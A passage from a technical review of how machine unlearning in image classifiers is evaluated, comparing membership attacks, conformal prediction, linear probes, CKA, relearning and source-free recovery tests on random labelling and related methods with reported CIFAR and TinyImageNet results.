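The entropy plots compare groups of images, but a membership test is applied to one image at a time. Networks classify some photographs much more confidently than others, even among photographs they were not trained on. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses U-LiRA, a method in which the attacker builds a separate test for each photograph.

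The attacker trains many networks of the same kind. Some learn the photograph and then unlearn it, and others never see it. For each network, the attacker records the probability p of the true label and converts it to a score:

φ = log(p / (1 − p))

The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from the networks that unlearned the photograph and another to the scores from those that never saw it, then checks which curve is higher at the target network's score. If the "unlearned" curve is higher, the attacker guesses that the photograph was in the training data.

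As an invented example, suppose networks that never saw a certain frog give it an average score of 3, which is a probability of 95 percent for "frog", with a standard deviation of 1. If unlearning leaves an average score of 3.5 with the same spread, the two curves overlap heavily and the attacker guesses correctly about 60 percent of the time. If wrong labels push the average down to −4, a probability of 2 percent, the curves barely overlap and the attacker is almost always right. This works even though the score moved away from what is typical of training data, because the attacker can use a gap in either direction.

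Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 photographs from one class. Without unlearning, the attack was right more than 85 percent of the time. Against the two best unlearning methods, a standard attack that used one rule for all photographs was right less than 60 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while U-LiRA was still right more than 70 percent of the time. Every method made some of the forgotten photographs easier to identify than before unlearning. U-LiRA is demanding because it assumes an attacker who knows the training and unlearning procedures and has the computing power to train thousands of networks.

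Hayes and colleagues did not test random labelling, but they found that unlearning for too long can reverse its effect. A language model had memorised 100 strings of random characters, and the attack on these strings was weakest after two epochs of unlearning. By the tenth epoch, the attack worked as well as it had before unlearning. The researchers attribute such reversals to changes large enough to make an example stand out, for instance by giving it an extremely high loss.

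Random labelling can do well against a strong attack. In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) made ResNet-18 networks forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10, then used a recent attack called RMIA to rank photographs by how likely they were to be training data. The score is the chance that the attack ranks a random forgotten photograph above a random unseen one, so 50 percent is ideal. Forgotten photographs scored 51.3 percent after random labelling and 50.9 percent after SalUn, compared with 64.2 percent for retained photographs in a retrained network. By this measure, wrong labels had removed most of the trace that training leaves in the outputs.

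This good result depended on access to the retain set. Without it, random labelling scored 61.9 and SalUn 61.1, and both networks still classified every forgotten photograph correctly. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny notes that wrong labels can easily ruin a network unless the engineer uses small training steps and stops early, so these runs may have changed the networks very little.

Gradient ascent without the retain set scored 49.8, almost the ideal 50, but the network's accuracy was only about 5 percent on forgotten, retained and test photographs alike. A network that no longer works gives an attacker no way to tell which photographs it was trained on, so a membership score means little without the accuracy. An average score near 50 could also hide two opposite failures, if the network still fits some forgotten photographs better than unseen ones and fits others worse. U-LiRA would be more likely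 to catch this mixture, because it compares the network's output on each photograph with other models' outputs on the same photograph.

### Why a very low membership score is a bad sign

Many papers use a simpler attack that learns one rule, roughly that confident outputs indicate training data. They report the share of forgotten photographs that the attack classifies as training data. A lower share does not necessarily mean better privacy.

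*Tackling Fake Forgetting through Uncertainty Quantification* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this share after networks were made to forget a random tenth of CIFAR-10. It was 86.9 percent for a retrained ResNet-18, 74.2 percent after random labelling and 57.6 percent after SalUn. The retrained network had never seen these photographs, but the attack mistook most of them for training data because a good network is confident about most ordinary photographs, whether or not it trained on them.

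The correct score for this attack is therefore about 87 percent. The attack classified 13 percent of the photographs as unseen when the network had not been trained on them, but 42 percent after SalUn. SalUn had made the network less confident about many forgotten photographs than about photographs it had never been trained on. The low score shows only that the original attack relied on the wrong sign. An attacker who knows this can reverse the rule and look for clear, ordinary pictures on which the network has unusually low confidence.

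*PeriUn*, by Yoo, Han and colleagues, reports the opposite measure, the share of forgotten examples classified as unseen, so too much unlearning produces a high score. On CIFAR-100, the share was 46.1 percent for a retrained ResNet-50, 73.7 percent after random labelling and 91.8 percent after SalUn. The direction of the score causes confusion. Shi and colleagues mark a lower share as better in one table and a higher share as better in another, although they also report the distance from retraining, which avoids the problem.

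The result from Graves and colleagues needs the same caution. Their attack identified none of the forgotten examples as training data after one epoch of training with wrong labels. We can't tell whether zero was the right score or far too low without the attack's score on a network trained from scratch on the remaining data.

### The true label among the plausible answers

A network that calls a frog a truck may still consider "frog" a close second. Shi and colleagues look for such cases with *conformal prediction*, a method that replaces a single answer with a set of plausible ones. It works in four steps:

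1. Set aside some photographs that the network has not trained on. Shi and colleagues used 2,000.
2. For each one, compute 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label.
3. Find the threshold that 95 percent of these values stay below.
4. For any new photograph, include every label whose own value of 1 − p is below the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.9, the set contains every label with a probability above 10 percent. A network that gives "truck" 55 percent, "frog" 30 percent and the other classes very little has the set {truck, frog}. Shi and colleagues call it *fake forgetting* when the network gets a forgotten photograph wrong but the true label is still in the set. They counted such cases on CIFAR-10:

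| Share of data forgotten | Network | Wrong answers on forgotten photographs | True label still in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Retrained | 431 | 132 (30.6%) |
| 10% | Random labelling | 380 | 173 (45.5%) |
| 50% | Retrained | 2,745 | 1,573 (57.3%) |
| 50% | Random labelling | 2,625 | 1,795 (68.4%) |

After random labelling, an observer could recover the true label as a plausible answer for about half or more of the mispredicted photographs. This is good evidence against treating errors as forgetting. It is much weaker evidence that the network still holds information *about those photographs*, because the true label was also a plausible answer for many of the retrained network's mistakes. Shi and colleagues say they do not accuse the retrained network of fake forgetting. Only the difference between the two networks, 15 points in one case and 11 in the other, could count against random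 labelling.

Some of this is inevitable because the threshold is set so that 95 percent of unseen photographs keep their true label in the set. A network that treats forgotten photographs like unseen ones should keep the true label for about 95 percent of them too. The retrained network did so for 94.1 percent, and the network after random labelling for 97.0 percent. Removing the true label from every set would make a network behave less like the retrained one. That makes sense only if the goal is to make the network fail, which Shi and colleagues offer as a second way to read their results, for uses such as removing bias.

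*Rethinking Evaluation Metrics for Machine Unlearning* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2025), an earlier version of this work, applied the same idea to the membership attack. After random labelling, the attack classified 1,289 of 5,000 forgotten photographs as unseen, but "training data" was still a plausible answer for 78.4 percent of those. For the retrained network, it classified 654 as unseen, and "training data" was still plausible for 32.0 percent of them. Many of the extra photographs classified as unseen after random labelling were therefore borderline cases.

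### Which photographs the network gets wrong

Two networks can make the same number of errors on different photographs. Yoo and colleagues sorted 3,000 random CIFAR-10 photographs by the original network's confidence and checked how a retrained ResNet-18 classified each one. Classifications hardly changed for the photographs about which the original network had been most confident. Most of the changes from right to wrong were among photographs near the boundary between two classes, where the original network had been less sure. This fits Feldman's memorisation scores, which tend to be low for an unmistakable frog and higher for an unusual one.

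Random labelling gives wrong labels to easy photographs as well as hard ones, so even an unmistakable frog gets one. In Yoo and colleagues' tests, accuracy on the forgotten photographs fell to 80.6 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.6 percent after retraining, and to 48.7 percent on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.2 percent. Golatkar and colleagues had found too few errors after random labelling, so the method does not consistently overshoot or undershoot. The outcome depends on how long and how hard the engineer trains. Even when the number of errors is right, they may fall on the wrong photographs. If a network fails on a clear frog but recognises harder ones, an observer has reason to suspect that someone made it forget the clear one.

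Yoo and colleagues propose PeriUn, a method that gives wrong labels only to the photographs with the lowest confidence. On CIFAR-100 they used it with SalUn and relabelled the bottom 30 percent. Accuracy on the whole forget set rose from 73.2 to 76.2 percent, the same as after retraining. The share that the membership attack classified as unseen fell from 91.8 to 33.8 percent, about 12 points below the target of 46.1.

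The best accuracy match on CIFAR-10 came from relabelling only a tenth of the forget set, or 300 of the 3,000 photographs. The method therefore scored well on an output test without attempting to remove the influence of the other 2,700. This may be harmless if a retrained network would have treated those photographs almost identically, but someone whose photograph is among them asked for its removal and cannot learn from the accuracy match whether any trace of it remains.

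### The class with the lowest probability

If the engineer draws new random labels from the nine wrong classes, the best output gives each wrong class a probability of 1/9 and the true class zero. Suppose training gets close to this, so that for a forgotten frog the network gives "frog" 0.2 percent and every other class about 11 percent. Its accuracy on such photographs is zero because it never answers "frog", but anyone who sees all ten probabilities can identify the true class by picking the lowest.

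A network that always ranks the true class last gives as much information about that class as one that always ranks it first. With ten equally common classes, identifying the true one takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and the outputs of either network provide all of it. A network with no information about the photograph would rank the true class last only one time in ten.

A retrained network would also reveal the class, since it would answer "frog", so the engineer need not hide the class if the other frogs make it obvious. But a network that always gets a photograph wrong can still have the knowledge needed to get it right. To put "frog" last every time, it must either recognise frogs or remember this picture. In random-subset deletion, recognising frogs is not enough, because the network must still put "frog" first for all the others. Some detail of the forgotten photograph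 has to trigger the different treatment, and unlearning should have removed the network's memory of that detail.

An observer may not be able to identify the true class from these outputs. Many services return only the top answer, and if that answer is a wrong class chosen at random, it rules out only one class in ten, which is 0.15 bits of information. Training may also stop well short of its target, so that the true class, "frog", does not have the lowest probability. Including the true label in the random draw, or using an untrained network's outputs as targets as Chundawat and colleagues do, keeps the true class from standing out as the lowest. The outputs would still be spread evenly across all ten classes, which is the pattern Golatkar and colleagues found so conspicuous.

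### When the whole class is gone

In class deletion, if the retrained network still has an output for "frog", it learns to give that output almost no probability for any photograph, because it has never seen an image with that label. "Frog" therefore ranks last whether the photograph shows a frog, a truck or a ship. A probability that is the same for every photograph can't be used to tell what a particular one shows, so the argument from the lowest probability does not directly apply here. It would apply only if the unlearned network gave "frog" a lower probability for frogs than for trucks.

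When a model is meant to forget one of ten classes, the probabilities it gives the other nine are more useful than the probability it gives the forgotten one. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without the automobile class, then tested it on automobiles. It classified most of them as trucks, the most similar class in its training data. Random labels instead train a network towards giving an automobile equal probabilities of being a frog or a truck.

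Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny measured the difference with a test based on the score for the neighbouring class. A simple classifier learns from test images of the remaining classes which "truck" scores are typical of trucks. The test then gives the percentage of automobiles whose "truck" score the classifier accepts as typical of a truck. The best result is the one closest to retraining.

| Forgotten class and its neighbour | Retraining | Random labelling | SalUn |
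|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, truck (CIFAR-10) | 89.6 | 34.3 | 5.2 |
| Digit 8, digit 3 (MNIST) | 73.9 | 45.6 | 6.1 |
| Beaver, shrew (CIFAR-100) | 75.0 | 8.9 | 4.0 |

All these networks can have near-zero accuracy on the forgotten class and so pass the usual check for class deletion, but the test still easily separates them from retrained networks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny presents the test as a membership attack, but it shows that somebody deliberately removed automobiles, not whether a particular photograph of one was in the training data. The observer also needs retrained networks to know which neighbour to look at and what score to expect. The difference from a retrained network may not matter to a company that only wants its system to stop recognising something.

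### If the outputs match perfectly

Output tests are better at detecting failed unlearning than at confirming that unlearning succeeded. For example, an engineer could leave the original network untouched and put a small program in front of it that stores the 100 photographs and the ten probabilities a retrained network gave for each. When someone submits one of these photographs, the program returns the stored probabilities. It passes all other photographs to the network.

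On the forgotten photographs, this system matches retraining exactly in accuracy, entropy, membership scores, plausible labels and the errors on individual photographs. Yet the network has unlearned nothing, and the system now contains complete copies of those photographs. A tester might discover this by submitting slightly altered copies, which the program would not recognize and the original network would label confidently. But the engineer could extend the program to cover those too, and no finite list of queries rules out every such arrangement.

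Nobody is likely to unlearn in exactly this way, but further training can have a similar result if the last layers learn to correct the answers while the earlier layers stay the same. Yong and colleagues' category of output forgetting covers this case. Checking for it requires access to the network's inner layers.

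## What remains in the inner layers and how quickly it returns

Two networks can give identical answers to every photograph in a collection and still represent the photographs differently. Yong and colleagues prove this with a simple construction. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, the final layer turns a representation of 512 numbers into ten scores, so there are at least 502 independent directions in which the representation can move without changing any score. Take a retrained network and add a vector v, pointing in one of those directions, to the representation of every forgotten photograph:

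h′(x) = h(x) + v, where wₖ · v = 0 for every class k

The scores stay the same, so any test based on them gives the same result. But someone who can read the representations can identify every forgotten photograph by the size of its component along v.

This proves only that such a network can exist. To find out whether wrong labels produce one, researchers have to measure the inner layers, and each of their measurements can be misleading.

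### How to measure what is left

An engineer trains a linear probe on the frozen representations of labelled photographs from every class, including the forgotten one. A high score on the forgotten class means that a flat boundary can still separate its representations from the others. But the probe learns from correct labels, so it can also separate a class that the network never knew. Lee and colleagues divide the probe's accuracy by the original network's accuracy and call the result the "knowledge retention rate". By that measure, even a network retrained without the forgotten class can seem to have retained knowledge of it. The score also depends on how long the engineer trains the probe, and it doesn't count false alarms, so a probe that labels too many photographs "frog" does well on frogs at the expense of the other classes.

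*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares two networks without training anything. For each network, one takes the representations of the same photographs, subtracts their average, and makes a table of the dot products between every pair. CKA measures how well the two tables, K and L, agree:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of K and L, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of K's squared entries. Suppose each representation is a single number, and one network places three photographs at −1, 0 and 1. Its CKA with a network that places them at −2, 0 and 2 is 1, because the arrangement is the same, while its CKA with a network that places them at 1, −2 and 1 is 0. Rotating or rescaling all of a network's representations does not change CKA, which is useful because two training runs rarely use the same numbers for the same purpose.

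A low CKA shows that two networks arrange photographs differently, but not what information either one contains. Networks can also differ despite a high CKA, because the calculation subtracts the average and so removes any shift that all the photographs share. The network in Yong and colleagues' proof therefore gets a perfect score of 1 when CKA is computed on the forgotten photographs alone, even though v marks every one of them.

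The *Information Difference Index* of Jeon and colleagues covers several layers at once. It uses *mutual information*, I(Z; Y), which measures how much a layer's activations Z reveal about Y, in this case whether a photograph belongs to the forgotten class. For a network u, one adds up its excess over a retrained network r across the layers, and then divides by the same sum for the original network:

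D(u) = Σ_ℓ [ I(Z_ℓ of u; Y) − I(Z_ℓ of r; Y) ]

index = D(unlearned) / D(original)

An index of 0 means that the unlearned network reveals as much as the retrained one, and an index of 1 means that it reveals as much as the original. For example, if the original network's layers reveal a total of 0.5 bits more than the retrained network's, and the unlearned network's layers reveal 0.4 bits more, the index is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. A negative index means that the unlearned network reveals less than the retrained one.

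Researchers can't calculate mutual information exactly for such long lists of numbers, so they train another small network to estimate it. The estimate measures how easily that network can extract the information, since the pixels already contain all of it. The index is also unstable when the original and retrained networks barely differ, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

In a relearning test, the engineer briefly trains the unlearned network on some of the forgotten photographs with their correct labels and counts the steps until accuracy returns. The count depends on the learning rate, the number of photographs and the network's starting point. If unlearning has pushed the score for "frog" far down, the network may need more steps than a retrained one even though its features are intact. The network can also regain accuracy on the forgotten frog photographs by learning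 to label every image "frog".

All four measurements need a retrained network for comparison, because only recovery beyond what that network allows is evidence of something left behind.

### A network that forgot aeroplanes

Yong and colleagues applied seven unlearning methods to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, to make it forget all 5,000 training photographs of aeroplanes. As a reference, they trained ten networks without the aeroplanes, and an eleventh that they held out as a check. One of the seven methods is "Amnesiac", which they credit to Graves and colleagues without stating which of that paper's two methods they used. They almost certainly used random labelling, because their settings (five epochs, batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.001) are for further training, which random labelling requires, while the other method mainly subtracts stored updates.

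The table gives accuracies in percent for six of the methods. The last column is the average CKA with the ten retrained networks, computed on aeroplanes alone. SCRUB trains a copy of the network so that its outputs differ from the original's on forgotten data and match them elsewhere. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forgotten data, and POUR-P removes a direction from the representation. None of these three uses wrong labels.

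| Network | Aeroplanes | Other classes | Probe on aeroplanes | CKA on aeroplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.2 | 0.580 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 98.7 | 45.1 | 0.800 |
| Amnesiac (relabelling) | 0.0 | 97.9 | 74.7 | 0.087 |
| Boundary Unlearning | 13.6 | 84.3 | 49.4 | 0.443 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 27.6 | 54.2 | 0.017 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 99.0 | 46.0 | 0.517 |
| SSD | 0.0 | 97.4 | 70.2 | 0.603 |
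| POUR-P | 0.0 | 98.4 | 83.4 | 0.627 |

The relabelled network's answers are almost indistinguishable from those of a retrained one. It recognises no aeroplanes, and its accuracy on the other classes has fallen by less than one percentage point. But the probe identifies 74.7 percent of the aeroplanes from its inner layers, about 30 points more than from those of the retrained network. That difference is more than half the gap between the probe's results on the retrained and original networks.

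The CKA of 0.087, compared with about 0.8 between retrained networks, shows that relabelling rearranged the network's representations of aeroplanes in a way that retraining would not. The low score is not evidence of leftover information about aeroplanes, because the original network, which retains all its learned information, scores higher, at 0.580.

A network can have such a low CKA and still allow a good probe because the CKA in the table compares aeroplanes only with one another, while the probe just has to separate them from everything else. Random labels push one aeroplane towards the frogs and a similar one towards the trucks, which could easily scramble how the aeroplanes are arranged relative to one another. Yong and colleagues also drew two-dimensional maps of the representations, in which the relabelled network's aeroplanes still formed their own cluster.

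The encoder had changed. Yong and colleagues calculated how far and in which direction the average aeroplane representation moved during unlearning, and compared this with the move from the original network to a retrained one. The cosine of the angle between the two moves, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.77 for the relabelled network and 0.96 for the held-out retrained network. The relabelled network's move was also about 1.6 times as long as the retrained network's, so relabelling had moved the average aeroplane representation in roughly the right direction, but too far. On the other nine classes, the cosine was only 0.28 for the relabelled network, compared with 0.54 for the held-out one.

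Yong and colleagues compared these differences with the natural variation between retrained networks by resampling the ten networks 10,000 times. The relabelled network fell outside the normal range on all six measures. The held-out retrained network stayed inside it on five, and its result on the sixth was inconclusive. Every network, including the retrained ones, started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, which probably makes the retrained networks more alike than fully independent ones would be and the test therefore stricter.

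The original and retrained networks differ mostly in their late layers. In the first three of the four stages that Yong and colleagues examined, even the original network had a CKA of about 0.9 with a retrained one. Early layers detect edges and textures that help identify every class, so removing aeroplanes hardly affects them. Only Boundary Unlearning and UNSIR disrupted these layers, and both also reduced accuracy on the other classes. Their probe scores are close to the retrained network's, but UNSIR's network misclassifies nearly three quarters of the photographs in the other classes.

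Methods that don't use wrong labels can have the same problem. The probe recovered 70 percent of the aeroplanes after SSD and 83 percent after POUR-P, which was designed to change the representation. After SCRUB, the probe's result was within a percentage point of its result after retraining. CKA, which is also a reasonable measure of the inner layers, ranks POUR-P and SCRUB in the opposite order, with POUR-P closer to retraining.

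### Five photographs and a stopwatch

Yong and colleagues then tried to restore the class by training on five aeroplane photographs. They counted the epochs until the network recognised 90 percent of the test aeroplanes. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that level, after 44 to 48 epochs. All three SSD runs reached it sooner, after 25 to 35 epochs, and kept an accuracy of about 80 percent on the other classes. SCRUB needed only four or five epochs, but by then the network got every other class wrong, so it may have been labelling everything as an aeroplane.

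The relabelled network did not reach 90 percent in any of its three runs. By this test, the class was harder to restore after relabelling than after retraining. The probe suggests the opposite, as does what Golatkar and colleagues found when they retrained on all the data.

Yong and colleagues do not explain this result, but the probe is trained on 5,000 labelled aeroplanes and only has to find a boundary around them, while the relearning test uses five. If random labels scattered the aeroplanes within their cluster, five examples may not be enough to locate the rest. Relabelling may also have pushed the score for "aeroplane" so low that the training allowed in the relearning test could not raise it again. Either way, someone with a few photographs may fail to restore a class that someone with thousands could restore easily, so a failed relearning test does not show that the class is gone.

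### The final layer turns away

*An Illusion of Unlearning?* tracked a ResNet-18 as it was trained with random labels to forget aeroplanes. The model's accuracy on aeroplanes dropped to nearly zero within the first few training steps, but the score of a linear probe, repeated throughout training, hardly changed.

After unlearning, the final layer's weights for each retained class still lined up with that class's average representation, as neural collapse predicts. For the forgotten class, the weights had turned away from the average, but the representations of its photographs still clustered around it. The paper proves that this is the best solution for gradient ascent, assuming that the original network shows perfect neural collapse and that the class averages do not move. It states, without proving it, that a similar argument holds for random labels.

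The researchers also applied random labels with the encoder frozen, training only the final layer. When they removed one class from CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to zero on that class and was 93.4 percent on the other nine, compared with 92.9 percent when they trained the whole network. When they removed ten classes from CIFAR-100, training only the final layer left accuracy at 2.3 percent on the forgotten classes and 74.1 percent on the rest, compared with 0 and 72.2 percent for the whole network. A network can therefore pass the usual accuracy checks for class deletion with its encoder unchanged.

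The first three numeric columns below give the linear probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent, averaged over several choices of class. The last column shows the effect of the paper's own remedy. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Classes removed | Original | Retrained | Random labelling | Random labelling with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.0 | 77.4 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
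| CIFAR-10, three | 94.0 | 67.3 | 90.3 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.0 | 85.2 | 79.0 | 59.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.9 | 60.9 | 72.1 | 66.4 |
| TinyImageNet, one | 60.8 | 46.4 | 58.0 | 32.8 |
| TinyImageNet, twenty | 66.1 | 30.4 | 57.8 | 36.6 |

In five of the six cases, the probe recovers more after random labelling than after retraining, by 11 to 27 points. This agrees with Yong and colleagues, although the retrained baseline for one CIFAR-10 class is much higher here (77 percent, compared with their 45). The two teams trained their networks and probes differently, so a probe's score means little without a retrained network from the same experiment to compare it with.

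The exception is one class of CIFAR-100, where the retrained network scores highest, above even the original. This can't reflect greater knowledge of the class, because the retrained network never saw it. False alarms probably explain part of the result. The retrained network never learned to group the class tightly, so the probe may draw a loose boundary around it that takes in some photographs from other classes. In that experiment, the probe's accuracy on the kept classes was about two points below the retrained network's own. The sample was also small, with five classes of 100 test photographs each, and scores varied widely between classes.

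The *nearest class centre* rule, another way to read the features, gives a larger excess than the probe on some data and none on other data. It needs no training and assigns each photograph to the class whose average representation is closest. On one class of CIFAR-10, it recognised 80 percent of the forgotten photographs after random labelling, against 47 percent in a retrained network. This 33-point excess was twice as large as with the probe. On TinyImageNet there was no excess. The rule scored 69 percent after random labelling and 71 percent after retraining with one class removed, and 43 and 44 percent with twenty removed. A trained probe could still separate the forgotten classes more easily than in a retrained network, but the classes were not grouped more tightly.

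Recovery of this kind varies a lot between methods. *FG-OrIU* (2026) tests systems that receive one deletion request after another. It freezes each network's encoder and trains a new final layer on all the data. The new layer restored between 15 and 70 percent of the original performance on the forgotten classes. The paper attributes this to existing methods mainly constraining the output, which weakens the features but leaves their core structure in place.

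### The same wrong labels with other weights free to move

If a network can fit the wrong labels by adjusting its final layer, the outcome may depend less on the labels than on which weights are allowed to change. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* allows a direct comparison, because several of its experiments use random labels and differ mainly in which weights they update.

Freezing the encoder leaves every feature in place by definition. SalUn, which updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set, does no better than updating everything. After SalUn removed one class of CIFAR-10, the probe scored 92.6 percent, compared with 92.5 percent for ordinary random labelling. The weights SalUn selects can include the final layer's, so the easy solution is still available.

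The paper's remedy closes off that solution. The engineer no longer trains the final layer but calculates it from the features. At the start of each epoch, the weights for class k become the average representation μₖ of that class, minus the overall average μ, scaled to a length of one:

wₖ = (μₖ − μ) / ‖μₖ − μ‖

These weights stay fixed until the next epoch, so the random labels can change only the encoder. If the representations of aeroplanes move as a group, the weights for "aeroplane" then move with them. The network stops recognising aeroplanes only when their representations no longer form a distinct group.

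The probe then recovers less in every case, and much less on TinyImageNet (last column of the table). So changing the encoder causes more forgetting in the representation, even with the same kind of label, but not enough to match retraining. With random labelling, the remedy brings the probe's score well below the retrained network's in only two of the six cases, both with a single class removed, although the paper reports this as a consistent result.

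The remedy also changes the network's own answers. With it, the network still recognised 80.7 percent of the photographs in the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, compared with none after ordinary random labelling. On CIFAR-10, then, the remedy mostly makes the outputs reveal knowledge that ordinary random labelling had also left in the network, so someone testing it would at least see that the unlearning had failed.

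By contrast, UNSIR's noise images, combined with the same remedy, reduced the network's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class to 12.9 percent and the probe's to 31.2 percent, while accuracy on the other nine classes stayed at 91.8 percent. The probe's accuracy on a retrained network was 77.4 percent. Wrong training targets can therefore remove more of a class from the representation than retraining would, which is also an error if the goal is to match retraining.

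### A linear map back to the old features

Jung and colleagues test for surviving features without training a new classifier on the forgotten class. Their recovery map is a single table of numbers A that turns the unlearned network's representations back into the original network's:

A · h_unlearned(x) ≈ h_original(x)

They fit the map A on photographs that include none of the forgotten ones, then apply it to the forgotten photographs. If unlearning had destroyed the features, a map fitted on other data should not recover them.

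On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the map restored accuracy on the forgotten data after all 14 existing unlearning methods they tried. According to the abstract, the restored accuracy was within "a few percent" of the original network's, but the introduction gives a gap of 5 to 15 percent. Fitting the map takes seconds. They also used another network to turn the recovered features into recognisable images. They conclude that unlearning methods distort the representation in a way that hides information from one particular final layer, and that a simple linear operation can undo the distortion.

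This map improves on a linear probe, which might learn the forgotten class from the labels it receives. But it uses the original network's representations, and anyone who has that network has no need to recover anything from the unlearned one. The map is therefore useful for diagnosing a method but is not a realistic attack. A map from a *retrained* network to the original would also restore some accuracy, because the two share many features, so that result should be subtracted here, as in the other tests. For photographs scattered across classes, a result 5 to 15 percent below the original would hardly be a recovery, since a retrained network already comes that close without a map.

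Their contraction method, which shrinks the representation of every forgotten photograph towards zero, is the only method in their comparison that withstands the map. Any linear map sends zero to zero, so it cannot spread the forgotten photographs out again. They report that the method also resists relearning, and argue that no new final layer can recover what it removes.

That last claim cannot hold in general for a single class. Suppose the contraction is perfect and every aeroplane has a representation of zero. An attacker can give the final layer a constant of 1 for "aeroplane" and 0 for every other class, and set the weights for "aeroplane" to zero. An aeroplane then scores 1 for "aeroplane" and 0 for everything else, while a frog that scores 8 for "frog" is still classified correctly. The new layer classifies every aeroplane correctly because contraction has gathered them at a point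 where no other photograph lies.

Contraction does destroy the differences between forgotten photographs. If the engineer removes frogs, trucks and ships together, all three end up at the same point and no final layer can distinguish them, a loss of information that ordinary relabelling does not guarantee. After contraction, however, an observer can still use that point to identify which photographs someone wanted the network to forget.

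### Recovery without any photographs

Most of these tests use photographs that an attacker might not have. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, try to restore a class with only the unlearned network and the name of the missing class. Their procedure for CIFAR-10 has four steps:

1. Generate random lists of numbers in the format of a representation, and let the final layer classify them, until there are 500,000 for each of the nine remaining classes.
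2. For each class, keep the 500 lists about which the final layer is most confident, with the label it gave them.
3. Keep also the 500 about which it is least confident, and label them with the forgotten class.
4. Freeze the encoder and train the final layer on these artificial examples.

The idea is that a forgotten class often lies in a region where the network has become unsure of its answer. Real photographs are used only at the end, to measure the result. The table gives average accuracy on the forgotten class, in percent. ViT-B/16 and Swin-T are vision transformers.

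| Network and data | After random labelling | After the recovery step | Retrained network after the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 12.8 | 71.6 | 32.7 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.7 | 81.9 | 46.7 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 0.8 | 49.6 | 39.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 12.4 |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 87.3 | 23.3 |
| ViT-B/16, TinyImageNet | 0.0 | 97.2 | 84.6 |
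| Swin-T, CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 77.0 | 22.4 |
| Swin-T, CIFAR-100 | 0.1 | 96.4 | 28.8 |
| Swin-T, TinyImageNet | 0.0 | 87.2 | 78.2 |

The step restores most of the class in eight of the nine cases. With the transformers, it lowers accuracy on the other classes by 1.5 to 7 points. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the relabelled networks recover 35 to 86 points more than retrained ones. On TinyImageNet the difference is only 9 to 13 points, because the retrained networks also recover a lot. For the transformers, a likely reason is that such networks usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, the larger collection from which TinyImageNet was taken. If so, the "retrained" transformers had already been trained on the forgotten classes and are a poor standard of comparison.

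Deleting the final layer's weights for the forgotten class does not prevent recovery. Dehghani and colleagues replaced these weights with random numbers in a network that had forgotten horses through random labelling. The step still recovered 76 percent of the horses, compared with 75 percent before the replacement. The retrained network reached 49 percent with the same replacement. The information that makes recovery possible must therefore be mostly in the encoder.

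To balance recovery against damage, they combine the gain on the forgotten class, R_f, with one minus the loss on the other classes, R_r:

score = 2 · R_r · R_f / (R_r + R_f)

They then subtract the retrained network's score for the same class to get the excess. For random labelling on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, their main table gives an excess of 0.58, but that is for automobiles, the class with the largest excess. Averaging their per-class results gives about 0.26. The excess is positive for all ten classes, but only 0.03 for birds and 0.07 for deer.

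The automobile class also suggests another reason for the excess. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny found that a network retrained without automobiles classifies most of them as trucks. If it classifies them confidently, they lie deep inside the truck region, and a procedure that searches for uncertain regions will miss them. Random labels make a network uncertain about automobiles, which puts them in the regions the procedure searches. So part of the recovery may come from uncertainty that unlearning created rather than from old features that survived it.

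The two-teacher method of Chundawat and colleagues fits this explanation. It trains the network towards equal probabilities on forgotten data. The recovery step restored 96 percent of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class on average, the highest figure for ResNet-18. Before that step, the network's average confidence in its answers was 26 percent on forgotten photographs and 96 percent on photographs it classified correctly. Dehghani and colleagues also show a map where the forgotten photographs have collapsed into a compact region of their own.

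They prove that one training step helps if the average artificial example points in roughly the same direction as the average real one, but in their measurements this alignment explains little of the outcome. For random labelling, the two averages were nearly at right angles, yet recovery was high. For retrained networks, the averages pointed in partly opposite directions, and the step still recovered a third of the class.

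The excess can also disappear when the network forgets more than one class. After random labelling of two CIFAR-10 classes, the step raised accuracy on them from 17 to 36 percent, a smaller gain than in the retrained network, where accuracy rose from 0 to 28 percent. On CIFAR-100, however, accuracy on two forgotten classes rose from 2.5 to 63.5 percent, while the retrained network recovered nothing. Dehghani and colleagues consider the version for several classes less reliable because it requires guessing which artificial example belongs to which class.

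### Photographs scattered across classes

Almost all of this evidence comes from deleting whole classes, where a network has a clear ability to lose. We can infer much less from it about the engineer's 100 photographs, since a probe would get most of them right even on a network retrained without them. Yong and colleagues limit their conclusions to whole classes for a related reason. Their measures track the average representation of a class, and removing ten of 5,000 frog images from the training data hardly changes the average for frogs.

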